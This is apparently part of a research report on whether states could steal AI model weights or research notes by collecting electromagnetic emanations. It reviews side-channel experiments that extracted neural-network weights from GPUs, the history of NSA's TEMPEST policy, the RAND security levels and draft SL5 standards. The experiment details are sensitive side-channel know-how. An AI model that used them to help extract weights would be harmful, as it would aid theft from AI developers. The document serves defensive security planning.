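| Experiment | Target | Sensor | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | Probe on the opened device | Up to 20 million | 9,564 weights and related values from two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe on the exposed chip | About 100,000 to 300,000 for a typical weight | All 288 weights of the first layer of a two-layer network |
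| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken | RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B | Antenna one metre away, through glass | 2 million | Signs of single weights, with seven neighbours already known |

Collecting the BarraCUDA recordings from the Jetson Nano took ten days. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports around 15 million recordings, within the experimenters' stated limit of 20 million.

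The one-metre test is the most striking result in the table and also the weakest. The team ran 4,000 inputs 500 times each to rank 5,106 possible values for a weight. The correct value came first in one of the model's matrices but fifth and twelfth in the other two, where an attacker who didn't know the answer would have chosen wrongly. The researchers called the attack a proof of concept that was not yet practical. Still, some information about the weights did pass through a metre of air and a sheet of glass. If a company had adapted a public model by changing a few of its weights, an attacker might need to recover only those, since the rest would already be available.

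The 2023 team was more optimistic about recovering whole models. They wrote that this would need more computing than they had, but no more than a well-funded company or state could supply, and they expected that attacking deeper layers would not take more recordings. At their six minutes a weight, a network with five million weights would take 57 years on the same equipment, or three weeks on a thousand copies of it. This supports their view for a small network, if the later layers are as easy as the early ones.

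Three of the same researchers have since helped to show that the later layers are harder to recover. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who could measure without noise, and tried to recover whole trained networks. An attack on a standard cipher needed fewer than ten recordings. An exact copy of a simple eight-layer network could need more than 150,000, though 5,000 were enough for a copy about as accurate as the original. An eleven-layer network needed 20,000 for a comparable copy. They failed to recover a 21-layer network even with 200,000 recordings, and the computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000.

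Eleven layers needed four times as many recordings as eight. If that rate continued, 21 layers would need about 2 million. This estimate is weak because it rests on two data points from different designs, but it is consistent with the failure at 200,000 recordings.

Rounding is one cause of the difficulty. Many AI chips store numbers in 16 bits, and in the common format Qaiss and colleagues studied, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078125 apart. If a running total is 8, the chip rounds the result back to 8 whether the next weight adds 0.001 or 0.002, so an attacker can't tell the two weights apart from that step's signal. Trained networks also discard variety as they work towards an answer, so the deeper layers receive fewer different inputs and the attacker has less to compare.

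The team then added noise to match the level in the BarraCUDA measurements. With 12.24 million recordings of a trained network, they recovered only 33.9 per cent of the first layer's weights exactly, and five of 288 in the second. The earlier experiment had done better because it used random weights and because the researchers used the true values of earlier weights to work out each new one. A real attacker would have only his own estimates, some of them wrong.

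This simulation is the closest the open literature comes to evidence about the upper limit of what a state could recover. A state with a perfect receiver could not have measured better than the simulated attacker, so better antennas alone would not have recovered the 21-layer network from the same number of recordings. But the limit applies only to the simulated method, which assumed that the signal depended only on the number of ones in a result or on how many bits changed. Other signals could carry more information, and Horvath and colleagues showed in 2026 that combining several moments when a chip uses the same weight reduced the recordings needed for one weight to about 10,000. Models that compute in whole numbers may also be easier to attack, a possibility Qaiss and colleagues did not test.

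Attackers can also benefit from recovering only part of a model. In simulated attacks, they kept the recovered layers and retrained the rest. This took less training data than starting from scratch, and the resulting model was better for designing inputs that fooled the original.

### What the laboratories left out

These experiments recorded one machine at a time, while an AI company may run thousands side by side. The number of recordings this kind of attack needs rises roughly in proportion to the power of the noise. If neighbouring machines raised that power a thousandfold above its level in the one-metre test, the attacker would need 2 billion recordings instead of 2 million, which would take 231 days at 100 a second. Moving the antenna from one metre to thirty would have a similar effect, because it would reduce the signal's power to a nine-hundredth in open space, and walls would reduce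 it further.

The attacker also has to know what the chip was processing. In some of their tests of leakage at a distance, Horvath and colleagues gave the model 32 identical requests at once. A commercial service would normally mix requests from different customers, and an eavesdropper might know only his own. If the model were spread over several chips, he would also have to work out which one held the weights he wanted.

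Horvath and colleagues thought in 2023 that an attacker could extend their method to data-centre GPUs by using several probes at once, at greater cost, but they did not try it. The attacker would have to place the probes inside a running server, where removing a cooler to reach the chip could make it overheat and shut down. When the researchers reported the weakness to Nvidia, the company acknowledged it and advised users to follow guidance on preventing physical access.

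None of the GPU experiments tested a shielded room. In the Kraken paper, Horvath and colleagues said metal shielding would stop the leakage at a distance but would help less against an attacker with physical access to the chip.

The largest difference between these experiments and the theft of a leading model is the number of weights. At six minutes each, a trillion weights would take 11.4 million years on the 2023 equipment, or 114 years on 100,000 copies of it. A state could work faster, perhaps much faster, but it would need a method that recovered many weights from each calculation, and none of these experiments demonstrated one on a large model.

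## What officials with access to the secrets decided to protect

University researchers don't know what intelligence services have achieved with emanations, but some of the officials who write protection rules have read secret reports on the subject. However, the rules and internal estimates are only as reliable as these officials' knowledge, and NSA's lectures suggest that they sometimes knew surprisingly little.

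### What NSA's early estimate rested on

Boak estimated that opponents were collecting emanations from very few American installations, and with little success. He based this mainly on NSA's own field tests. American engineers had found it hard to read machines outside the laboratory, and he assumed that Soviet engineers would too.

In his opening lecture, Boak told his students that NSA tried to make each kind of message more expensive to read than it was worth to an opponent, because securing every message completely would have cost too much. They therefore had to judge whether an opponent would spend limited resources on an attack, as well as whether the attack would work. Boak thought ordinary radio interception carried no risk for the Soviets. Collecting emanations usually meant getting equipment close to a guarded building, so an opponent would normally try radio first.

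This argument is a better guide to how many sites an opponent would attack than to how much the attacks mattered. Boak thought some Top Secret messages were almost infinitely valuable, and an opponent would presumably make a great effort to read those. If the Soviets were collecting emanations from only five American sites, they had probably chosen five of the most valuable.

Boak's second volume weakens the estimate further. He wrote that by about 1971 NSA's "essential ignorance about hostile SIGINT operations against us" was becoming an embarrassment. The agency knew the Soviets had a huge worldwide collection effort but had little hard information about what they were after or how well they were doing. It had put only a few man-years of sporadic work into the question before it set up an entire division to study the threat. Officials have withheld part of this passage, and the released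 text does not include the division's findings.

Boak therefore gave his first estimate when NSA, by his own later account, had little direct evidence about its main opponent. The estimate may still have been right, but Boak's security clearance is little reason for outsiders to give it extra weight, because it rested largely on American tests and on reasoning that anyone could follow.

### From weaknesses to proven threats

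NSA used to set its priorities according to which weaknesses in American communications it could fix, rather than how likely anyone was to exploit them. Boak explains in a chapter called "Threat in Ascendancy" that the agency assumed opposing services were at least as good as its own and asked what such a service could exploit. When its staff found a weakness, they looked for a technical remedy, such as a new cipher machine. If none existed, or the cost was horrendous, they tried to change procedures. If that failed too, they left the problem alone.

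NSA later began to rank its protective measures by threat in the strict sense, which requires evidence about the opponent. It could not afford to fix everything, and critics had accused it of overkill. One outside analyst had said, "These nuts want to secure the world." NSA also developed a method called VULTURE PROBE to estimate how much each measure would reduce an enemy's chance of success.

TEMPEST was the first programme this approach really changed. Boak called the earlier version unmanageably ambitious. Under the new version, how much suppression a machine needed depended on the sensitivity of its data and its physical surroundings. A machine in the middle of a guarded base could therefore radiate more than the same machine beside a public street.

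The change affects what outsiders can infer from an old standard. A strict rule from the 1960s mostly reflects what American engineers could do to American machines, because NSA assumed that the Soviets could do the same. A rule written after the change is more likely to reflect evidence about opponents.

The new method was also biased, because it gave priority to threats that NSA could prove, and passive collection leaves very little proof. A low ranking for emanations could mean that opponents rarely collected them or that nobody could tell whether they did. By 1981 NSA had its division for studying threats, and the Soviets had already sent at least four altered typewriters to the American embassy in Moscow. NSA did not discover them until 1984.

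NSA did not always follow its own method. After Vietnam, American planners thought another large war unlikely for a decade or more, which was a reason for NSA to concentrate on high-level strategic communications. Instead it made the largest investment in its history in equipment for troops in the field. Much of the early work on one system, TRI-TAC, went into protecting short wire lines, which Boak considered the least vulnerable links. He thought NSA had chosen the work it already knew how to do. Security spending can therefore be a poor guide to what officials fear, even when they have seen the intelligence.

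### What "too sanguine" meant

In a short update on TEMPEST in the 1981 volume, Boak wrote that an earlier judgement "may have been too sanguine". That judgement was that NSA had the problem reasonably well in hand, except in unusually difficult environments. His remark therefore doesn't show that NSA had learned the Soviets were collecting more than it had thought.

Most of Boak's reasons for revising it concerned the defence. Computers and other processors were spreading faster than NSA could track them, more people knew about emanations, and the agency was short of trained staff to test and repair equipment. Some test schedules had fallen two years behind. He also mentioned "more potent exploitation devices and techniques", but did not say who had them. He might have meant Soviet equipment or that of American testers, who had just learned to reproduce a computer screen from hundreds of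 yards away.

He also admitted that official interest in TEMPEST rose and fell. A dramatic demonstration would impress senior people for a while, and then they had to be educated again. Yet NSA and the services kept spending three to five million dollars a year on research and development. If spending stayed roughly the same while concern changed, an outsider could not have judged that concern from the budget.

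### Waiting for proof in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, NSA learned how hard it is to prove a threat. Even after American monitors had shown that soldiers' radio conversations were easy to overhear, doubters argued that the North Vietnamese and Viet Cong did not intercept communications at all, then that enemy listeners would not understand the soldiers' jargon, and finally that they could not react in time to use what they heard.

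Answering these objections took years. The Americans eventually captured an enemy listening unit, and its logs showed that the operators understood the traffic and could break the soldiers' home-made codes as they listened. Prisoners described networks of wire lines and couriers that warned enemy commanders where and when the Americans would strike, and with what force.

Even this proof changed little, because the remedy was the NESTOR voice-cipher unit, which soldiers disliked because they believed it reduced the range of their radios. NSA had found no such effect in its tests before deployment or in repeated investigations afterwards, but its own engineers in Vietnam eventually reported a loss of range of 10 per cent or more. The commander of American naval forces in Vietnam got better results by telling his pilots he would ground anyone who did not use the equipment, and then doing so.

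Losses of reconnaissance drones gave the Americans another way to prove a threat. By late 1966 only about half of the drones sent over North Vietnam were coming back. A military team called the Purple Dragons, which looked for security leaks in operations, examined every step of the flights and suspected a voice link between the launch and recovery bases. Staff used the link to discuss routes and times, sometimes more than a week ahead, and protected it only with a weak code.

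The team altered some messages on the link as a check. The Americans then quietly replaced the code with secure cipher machines, and losses fell sharply from the next day. When losses rose again a few months later, the team concluded that the enemy was exploiting the call signs of the aircraft that launched the drones. Changing the call signs helped for a few weeks, and adding NESTOR solved the problem. The enemy had brought down as many as two or three drones a week in the early days, but only one or two a year by the end. At $500,000 each, two or three a week would have cost $52 million to $78 million a year. Boak cautioned that more manoeuvrable drones, better command and control, and electronic warfare against enemy radars had also helped.

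An office that handles secret documents has no drone losses to reveal that someone is eavesdropping. An eavesdropper who reads its emanations takes no documents, and any damage may appear years later in a negotiation, if anyone notices it. Counter-intelligence officers could try something like the Purple Dragons' check by typing a false document on a machine they suspect is being monitored and waiting for an opponent to act on it. But this would work only if the opponent was listening to that machine and reacted visibly. Proof of emanation collection is therefore likely to come late or never, and a policy of waiting for it will tend to provide too little protection.

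### The cuts of the 1980s and 1990s

Military offices were slow to adopt a selective approach to TEMPEST. In January 1984 a national instruction, classified Secret, explained how to decide what protection a site in the United States needed. More than a year later, GAO visited ten Air Force TEMPEST officers and found that two had no copy and four of the other eight were still following older, stricter guidance. An Army TEMPEST officer who considered the instruction an excellent way to save money wrote in 1985 that another command had tried to keep field units from learning about it.

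One contractor that had planned to build two shielded enclosures used cheaper measures after an evaluation and saved an estimated $800,000. Other sites probably had too little protection, since an Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspections. An office in the mid-1980s might have been heavily shielded because the threat was serious, or because its security officer had never received the new guidance.

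GAO may have overstated the waste, because its auditors chose some sites in response to industry complaints and did not examine overseas posts or the protection of the most sensitive intelligence material. The Air Force estimated that TEMPEST protection added about 25 per cent to the price of equipment, but industry sources told GAO that it could more than double the price. Manufacturers of protected equipment had reason to favour strict rules, and the contractors who had to buy it had reason to object, although they eventually passed the cost on to the government.

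The end of the Cold War strengthened the case for cuts. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission sent its report, *Redefining Security*, to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence. According to the chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, a 1991 report by the CIA's inspector general had led to a review of TEMPEST protection inside the United States. The results suggested that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a weakness that opponents were very unlikely to exploit. In one case, two secret American programmes in the same building each required protection from the other's emanations, which helped to double the cost of renovation from $1.5 million to $3 million.

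Suppose, with invented figures, that domestic protection cost $300 million a year and that one interception would have done $3 billion of damage. The spending would have been worthwhile if it prevented at least one interception every ten years. Officials could estimate the cost from bills and contracts, but they had to guess how many interceptions they had prevented.

The Commission mainly argued that a foreign government would be unlikely to risk such an operation in a place it did not control. Collection also required expertise, a position near the target, and considerable time. The Commission called the domestic threat "minimal" and supported an active programme overseas. Two paragraphs later it made the stronger claim that there was an "absence" of a domestic threat. It recommended that agencies stop using TEMPEST countermeasures inside the United States unless they had specific evidence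 of a threat and their agency head's approval.

The Commission had some evidence that foreign spies avoided physical operations on American soil. It knew of no documented case in which a foreign agent had broken into a classified area in the United States, and a secret study had found that 40 years of domestic searches had uncovered few bugs. But a spy with a receiver in a nearby building doesn't need to break in or plant a bug. Foreign governments can also listen from the protection of their embassies, as the Soviets did when they intercepted microwave telephone links from theirs in Washington. The Commission's argument is convincing for an isolated factory in Kansas, but much less so for an office across the street from an embassy.

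### A list of countries

An interagency security committee issued *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* in 1993, and NSA released it with heavy redactions after an appeal. It divided places outside the United States into high, medium and low threat environments. In the high category, specialists had to review even equipment that handled only unclassified information. In the low category, they had to review a facility handling Secret information if it was within 200 metres of certain premises connected with a country on a threat list. The kind of premises is redacted, but embassies are an obvious possibility.

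A TEMPEST review did not have to lead to protection. The specialist also considered the volume of information, how long it would stay valuable, who controlled the surrounding space, and how strongly the equipment radiated. If the authorities could search the car park and remove a suspicious vehicle, they might not need to shield the building beside it. Passing a TEMPEST review is therefore poor evidence that an office faced a threat.

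In September 1995 the committee replaced the threat list it had borrowed from the FBI, which had compiled it without considering whether a country could collect emanations. NSA's threat office had researched that question and produced a new list of countries that, according to the covering memorandum, had shown hostile intentions towards American interests and "are known to exploit compromising emanations". This is one of the most direct official American statements that foreign governments were doing so.

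NSA used crayon to hide the names before releasing the list. Cryptome, a website that publishes government documents, recovered some of the names by lightening photocopies until the text showed through. It confidently read names including China, France, Germany, Hungary, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and Taiwan. It was less sure of others, including Poland, Cuba and Norway. It did not find Russia, but several names remain hidden, so Russia could still be on the list.

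The list probably combined countries that NSA had caught or strongly suspected with others that merely had the ability. In the annex, the committee described countries that "have the capabilities to use TEMPEST" against the US government, which is weaker than the memorandum's wording. A partly legible footnote marked some countries as "known to have" done something against American interests. The committee would not have needed the footnote if it had thought this was true of every country on the list. The presence of close American allies also suggests that "hostile intentions" was a loose description.

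The list is still better evidence than Boak's early estimate, because NSA compiled it specifically to identify foreign governments' abilities and motives. It supports the claim that countries other than the two superpowers were collecting emanations by 1995. It gives no ranges or targets, and it is more than thirty years old.

### Rules in force

Current American rules still rest largely on this framework. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a copy of an item in a defence security checklist, rates a site's failure to apply required countermeasures as a medium-severity weakness. The underlying national policy and instruction date from 2004, though the government has amended them. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) still lists the policy. Under the Defense Department's procurement rules as of November 2025, the office that needs protected equipment chooses the standard,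 and the example in the rules dates from 1992.

Agencies also have wide discretion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical security*, agency heads weigh the risks and decide whether they need TEMPEST measures for classified information. For other federal systems, agencies start from baselines, which are standard sets of security controls from a NIST catalogue. The catalogue's control on emanations, reproduced in CSF Tools' *National Emissions Policies and Procedures*, is not in any baseline. An agency that does not apply it may have judged the threat to be small, or may never have considered it.

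Old rules are therefore weak evidence about the present threat. Officials may have checked them against recent intelligence and seen no need for change, or may have kept them because replacing a standard takes years. Amendments to the American instruction might show which explanation is right, but the public cannot see most of the assessments behind the instruction.

Forty years after GAO's audit, Senator Ron Wyden and Congresswoman Shontel Brown asked the agency for a new investigation into whether the government and manufacturers of consumer electronics had adequate defences against emanation attacks (Wyden and Brown, 2026). They accused the government of failing to inform the public, and attached a background memorandum that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) had prepared for Wyden in January. Brown's office announced the request in March. The request shows that the two members were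 worried about protection, but it is not evidence of a new foreign operation.

In Europe, many NATO governments relaxed their rules after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Soft Tempest*, a paper written for a NATO audience, reported that member countries were still spending billions of dollars a year on electromagnetic security, and that this was hard to justify without a capable and motivated opponent. Many systems of medium sensitivity were moving from shielded equipment to zoning, in which staff place ordinary equipment too far from any place an eavesdropper could reach for the signal to be readable there. If a computer's signal is readable only within 20 metres and the nearest uncontrolled ground is 100 metres away, the computer may need no shielding. The paper also promoted software that makes emanations harder to read, so its argument that existing protection cost too much helped its case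 for that software.

Britain has recently moved in the opposite direction. On 12 December 2025 the Ministry of Defence sent suppliers a notice called *Introduction of Emanation Protection Policy* (2025). The policy covers electromagnetic, acoustic, magnetic and quantum signals, and will gradually apply to all the ministry's contracts that involve information classified Secret or above, and to some at the lower Official level. The ministry said that relaxing the requirements after the Cold War had been understandable, but that the geopolitical situation had since become much worse.

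A companion notice, *Installation Design Oversight of Industry Sites* (2025), described a "reinvigoration" of the regime. Officials may now audit suppliers' computer installations, including internal systems that support defence contracts. They look partly for information that leaks, by accident or because of tampering, into other signals or wires. The ministry evidently takes the problem seriously, since audits cost money and annoy suppliers.

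A change like this is better evidence than an old, unrevised rule, because somebody had to argue for the change. But the ministry's notice contains no example of an attack. Its references are a speech by the Defence Secretary about the dangerous state of the world and *Technical Security*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London by Anthony Finkelstein, a former government chief scientific adviser.

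Finkelstein argued that better cybersecurity was making remote hacking more expensive, so attackers would find bugs and emanations more attractive. Software-defined radio and machine learning were also making collection cheaper and easier. He thought the British authority responsible for finding eavesdropping devices could barely keep up, because its parent organisation worked on a largely commercial basis and had little money to invest. These are good reasons to expect more emanation collection, but he described no actual case, and he was arguing for more government attention to the field. Ministry officials may also have seen secret reports of attacks, though the reasons they gave in public would have been enough to justify the new policy.

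## What AI security planners can infer about present capabilities

A company that trains AI models has to decide how much to spend on defending against emanation collection, and unlike a defence ministry, it usually sees no secret reports. None of the cases described so far involves an AI company. Perhaps no state has tried to collect emanations from one, or perhaps a state has and nobody outside has heard about it. Planners can estimate how much weight to give the lack of reported cases.

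### How much silence proves

The steps that make an operation public can be put into a formula, with P for probability:

P(public) = P(noticed) × P(recorded and kept) × P(released by now)

If these chances were 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, their product would be 0.048, and outsiders would by now have heard of about one operation in 21. All the inputs to this model are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

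A planner might start by estimating a 50 per cent chance that a rival state has carried out one such operation. The chance of hearing nothing is 1 − 0.048 = 0.952 if it has and, ignoring false reports, 1 if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, hearing nothing lowers the planner's estimate to 0.952 / (0.952 + 1), or about 49 per cent.

Silence in the public record seems to be stronger evidence against a campaign than against a single operation. Suppose a state is equally likely to have run no operations or twenty, and each of the twenty has an independent 0.048 chance of becoming public. The chance that all twenty stay secret is 0.952²⁰, or about 0.37, so silence lowers the probability of a campaign from 50 to about 27 per cent.

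But releases are not independent, because one policy can keep every file closed. Suppose the 0.2 is the chance that a government opens its files at all. Then there is an 80 per cent chance that nothing comes out, however many operations there were. If the files do open, each operation has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 chance of appearing in them, so the chance that all twenty are missing is 0.76²⁰, or 0.4 per cent. The overall chance of silence is about 0.80, which leaves the probability of a campaign at about 44 per cent.

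When an attack is hard to hide, a lack of public reports is much stronger evidence that it has not happened. If an attack had an 80 per cent chance of being disclosed, the absence of any report would lower a 50 per cent estimate that it had happened to about 17 per cent. Ransomware is closer to this case, because criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim. A passive receiver in a rented flat is close to the opposite extreme, where a lack of reports is weak evidence.

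The formula covers only disclosure from the victim's side of an operation, but people in the service that runs it may also leak or write memoirs. If there is a 0.9 chance that the service keeps records and a 0.05 chance that somebody has leaked them by now, the chance of disclosure by this route is 0.045. The chance of disclosure by either route is then 1 − (0.952 × 0.955), or about 0.09, so the absence of any public report lowers a 50 per cent estimate to 48 per cent.

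With inputs like these, a planner's conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting estimate. A planner who starts at 90 per cent ends just below 90, and one who starts at 10 per cent ends at 9.6. They would do better to argue about physics, costs and motives than about the lack of public cases.

### Why the list of known cases stops early

The chance that someone has released a record by now depends on the age of the operation. The table gives the disclosure lag for the main cases, measured from the start of the operation or discovery. Where the date of first publication is uncertain, the lag may be shorter than listed.

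| Case | Began | First public account | Lag | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs spikes | 1943 | 2007 | 64 years | Official release |
| ENGULF | 1956 | 1987 at the latest | 31 years | Memoir |
| Antenna near the cryptocenter in Japan | 1962 | 2007 | 45 years | Official release |
| Gunman typewriters | 1976 | 1985 | 8 years | Officials talked to CBS News |
| NSA's catalogue of radars and reflectors | 2008 | 2013 | 5 years | Leak |
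| NSA's list of embassies | 2010 | 2013 | Under 3 years | Leak |

Recent cases on any such list must have short lags, whatever the true average, so the list can't show that secrets now come out faster. An operation that began in 2016 can appear on a list drawn up in 2026 only if its lag was ten years or less. If its lag is 45 years, it will join the list in 2061.

Suppose states carried out one emanation-collection operation a year from 1966 to 2026, and the delays before these became public were spread evenly between 0 and 60 years. By 2026 the public would know of about nine of the ten operations from 1966 to 1976, since they would be 55 years old on average and 55/60 is 92 per cent, but only about one of the ten from 2016 to 2026. Collection would appear to have nearly stopped, although its rate had never changed.

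The true position is probably worse, because some operations never become public and the short lags in the table came from unusual events. In the model above, a 0.2 chance of release may be fair for an operation from the 1960s, but for one from 2020 it might be 0.02. The chance of disclosure would then be about 0.005, and the absence of any disclosure would lower even odds only to 49.9 per cent.

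### How RAND rated the attack

AI companies and their advisers have to plan around this gap, and many now use a framework from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers at the level with the same number. RAND also scored 38 ways of stealing weights from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each kind of attacker. Three of these methods are shown here.

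| Attacker | Rough resources | Emanations and other side channels | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Bribery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OC4, ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 2 | 4 | 4 |
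| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks are needed to get them. A score of 3 therefore means that a top service has a middling chance of getting something useful this way from a company that has taken no special precautions, not a middling chance of stealing a whole model.

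RAND based the scores on interviews with 32 experts, including six government national security staff and eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. It did not publish a range for each score, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Side-channel attacks were one of two topics on which opinions differed especially widely, so a score of 3 could be the average of answers of 1 and 5. The interviewers also showed experts tentative scores and asked for corrections, which tends to pull answers towards the scores shown.

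The rule for including an attack in the list is easier to defend. RAND included an attack if someone had demonstrably used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened although the evidence was not public. This allows for the disclosure gap, but readers have to trust witnesses they can't question.

RAND gave public examples for emanations, and they vary in quality. One is that the CIA listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy. This closely resembles Philip Agee's story about Montevideo, so the example may rest on one memoir. Another is a 1988 US Navy security manual, according to which foreign governments "continually engage in attacks" to exploit emanations. This official assertion fits the 1995 threat list, but the quoted sentence names no country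 or incident. The best-supported example is an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. It proves that the attack is possible and cheap, but gives no evidence of who has used it.

Many of the national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If "vast majority" means at least nine in ten, an attack that insiders know of has at most a 0.1 chance of being disclosed. The chance must be lower across all attacks, because insiders miss some too. Even at 0.1, a planner who gives even odds that an attack has happened would lower that only to 47 per cent after finding no public report of one. The experts were talking about state attacks in general, most of which are probably hacking, and emanation collection should be harder to notice than hacking.

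RAND's framework defines an OC5 operation as having expertise "years ahead" of the public state of the art. RAND chose this definition so that companies could plan against such an operation, and did not measure how far ahead any service is. Citing the definition as proof of a secret lead is therefore circular.

### Weights, keys and pages of notes

According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak all the weights of a large model directly through a side channel, because the file is too big and the channel too slow. An attacker would do better to steal something small that gives access to the weights, such as an encryption key.

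Suppose a receiver could recover 1,000 bits a second from a building. This is generous, because researchers took six minutes to recover each weight from a Jetson computer, or about 0.04 bits a second if each weight had 16 bits.

| Target | Size in bits | Time at 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | A quarter of a second |
| Page of research notes, 3,000 characters | 24,000 | 24 seconds |
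| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | About 250 years |
| The same weights at a tenth of the size | 0.8 trillion | About 25 years |

The last row reflects RAND's advice on limiting how much data can leave a secure system. RAND told companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look, because weights stored at lower precision still work fairly well and part of a model may be useful without the rest. Even with that reduction, collecting emanations at this speed would be far too slow to take the whole file.

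A stolen key is useful only with the encrypted weights, which the attacker would have to get by another route, such as a bribed employee or a compromised network. Keeping the key inside the AI chip helps, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the threat models of commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

The row for research notes may matter most. RAND (2026) has extended its framework from model weights to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make a model better or cheaper to train. These can fit on a few pages, and researchers read and write them on ordinary screens in ordinary offices. The NSA was reading screens in foreign missions by 2010. If a foreign service copied the method, the office where researchers discuss the next model would be a more valuable target than the data hall where the current one runs.

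### Drafts and reports of 2025 and 2026

RAND recommended very little protection against emanations below its highest security levels. SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, has no measure specifically against emanations. At SL4, RAND said companies should guard against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks", for example by not putting the weights in a room with untrusted devices or beside a thin shared wall. SL5 requires the same protection as rooms for Top Secret intelligence material. RAND said that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

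The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants leading AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, written by Thiergart and colleagues and published in March 2026, is the most detailed public document on protecting AI systems from emanation collection. The draft requires rooms that hold protected systems to have shielding against radio signals, conditioned power supplies, walls that muffle sound, and no wireless equipment. Computers that handle model weights must sit in shielded racks built to an NSA specification.

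The drafters acknowledged that they did not know which TEMPEST zone the rooms belong to, how much the racks must weaken a signal, whether a reduced version of the NSA specification would do, or whether a company can credibly certify its own facility. An estimate of present capabilities would resolve these questions. For emanations, the drafters relied on a 1992 test standard whose title describes laboratory requirements for equipment, and they took their copies of that standard and the NSA specification from private websites.

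People who have held security clearances helped with the draft. The drafters thanked Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, and senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, noting that being named did not imply endorsement. A former official can recommend a measure without explaining why, so some classified knowledge may have influenced the draft, but readers can't tell which requirements it influenced, if any.

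The draft does not independently confirm RAND's assessment. It repeats RAND's definition of the strongest attacker almost word for word, including the figures of 1,000 people and $1 billion. At least three of the people it thanks, Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, are also in RAND's acknowledgements. Agreement between the two documents therefore partly shows that the same experts still held the same views.

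Other proposals are less specific. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a standard that would start with today's best practice and work up to protection against sophisticated states. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also asked governments to fund research on hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks. A phased standard is sensible for software, which companies can update, but riskier for buildings, because a data centre built under an early phase might never be able to meet a later one.

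The American government has started work on standards of its own. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, reported in August 2026 that NIST had released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres. The draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. For a workshop the month before, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from its own AI centre, CAISI. This work shows that officials take the security of AI data centres seriously, but it is not evidence that anyone has collected emanations from one.

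Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI security, took a more alarmed view. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has a section on side-channel security among the problems of data centres, and one on emissions security among those of the companies that develop models. Harris and Harris redacted parts of the public version and randomised the length of the gaps, so readers can learn less from these gaps than from those in NSA's lectures.

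The report's most quoted claim, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, is that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The details are redacted, so outsiders cannot check the cost or the damage. The claim is also about sabotage, so it is not evidence that a state can read data from a distance.

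The table shows grades for the main claims planners find in these documents, based on evidence from the rest of the record where relevant.

| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A major service has collected emanations from offices | NSA's leaked list of embassies | Strong, for 2010 and on home ground |
| Foreign governments collect American emanations | Navy manual of 1988, threat list of 1995 | Moderate, old and without cases |
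| Most advanced state attacks stay secret | Experts interviewed by RAND | Moderate, fits the known lags |
| A top service would have a middling chance against an ordinary company | Averaged scores from the same experts | Weak, because they disagreed widely |
| Emanations can't carry off a large model's weights | Expert opinion, arithmetic, published experiments | Fairly strong for the methods known |
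| AI systems need racks shielded to an NSA specification | Judgement of Thiergart and colleagues | Weak as evidence of a threat, since they left the level open |

### Rules for deciding without proof

Planners who accept these grades can still disagree about what to do, because they follow different rules for acting on poor evidence.

A cautious planner assumes that the opponent is as good as the best known service. In practice that is NSA, because outsiders have seen more of its documents than anyone else's. The strongest argument for this rule is that the documents are old, so any rival has had since 2013 to copy the catalogue, as Ossmann did with its simplest devices. RAND adds that planners often overestimate what an attack costs a state, because they include development costs that the state has already paid. Once a service has the radar and a trained crew, using them on one more building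 costs little.

The rule gives planners no stopping point, since they can always imagine a better receiver than the one a shield was designed for. It also leaves out location. NSA's listed operations were all on home ground, an advantage that a Chinese or Russian team outside a data centre in Ohio would not have. The comparison with NSA fits better if the data centre is abroad and the opponent is the host government. RAND warned that companies based in countries whose intelligence services operate on their own soil would find it significantly harder to secure their weights.

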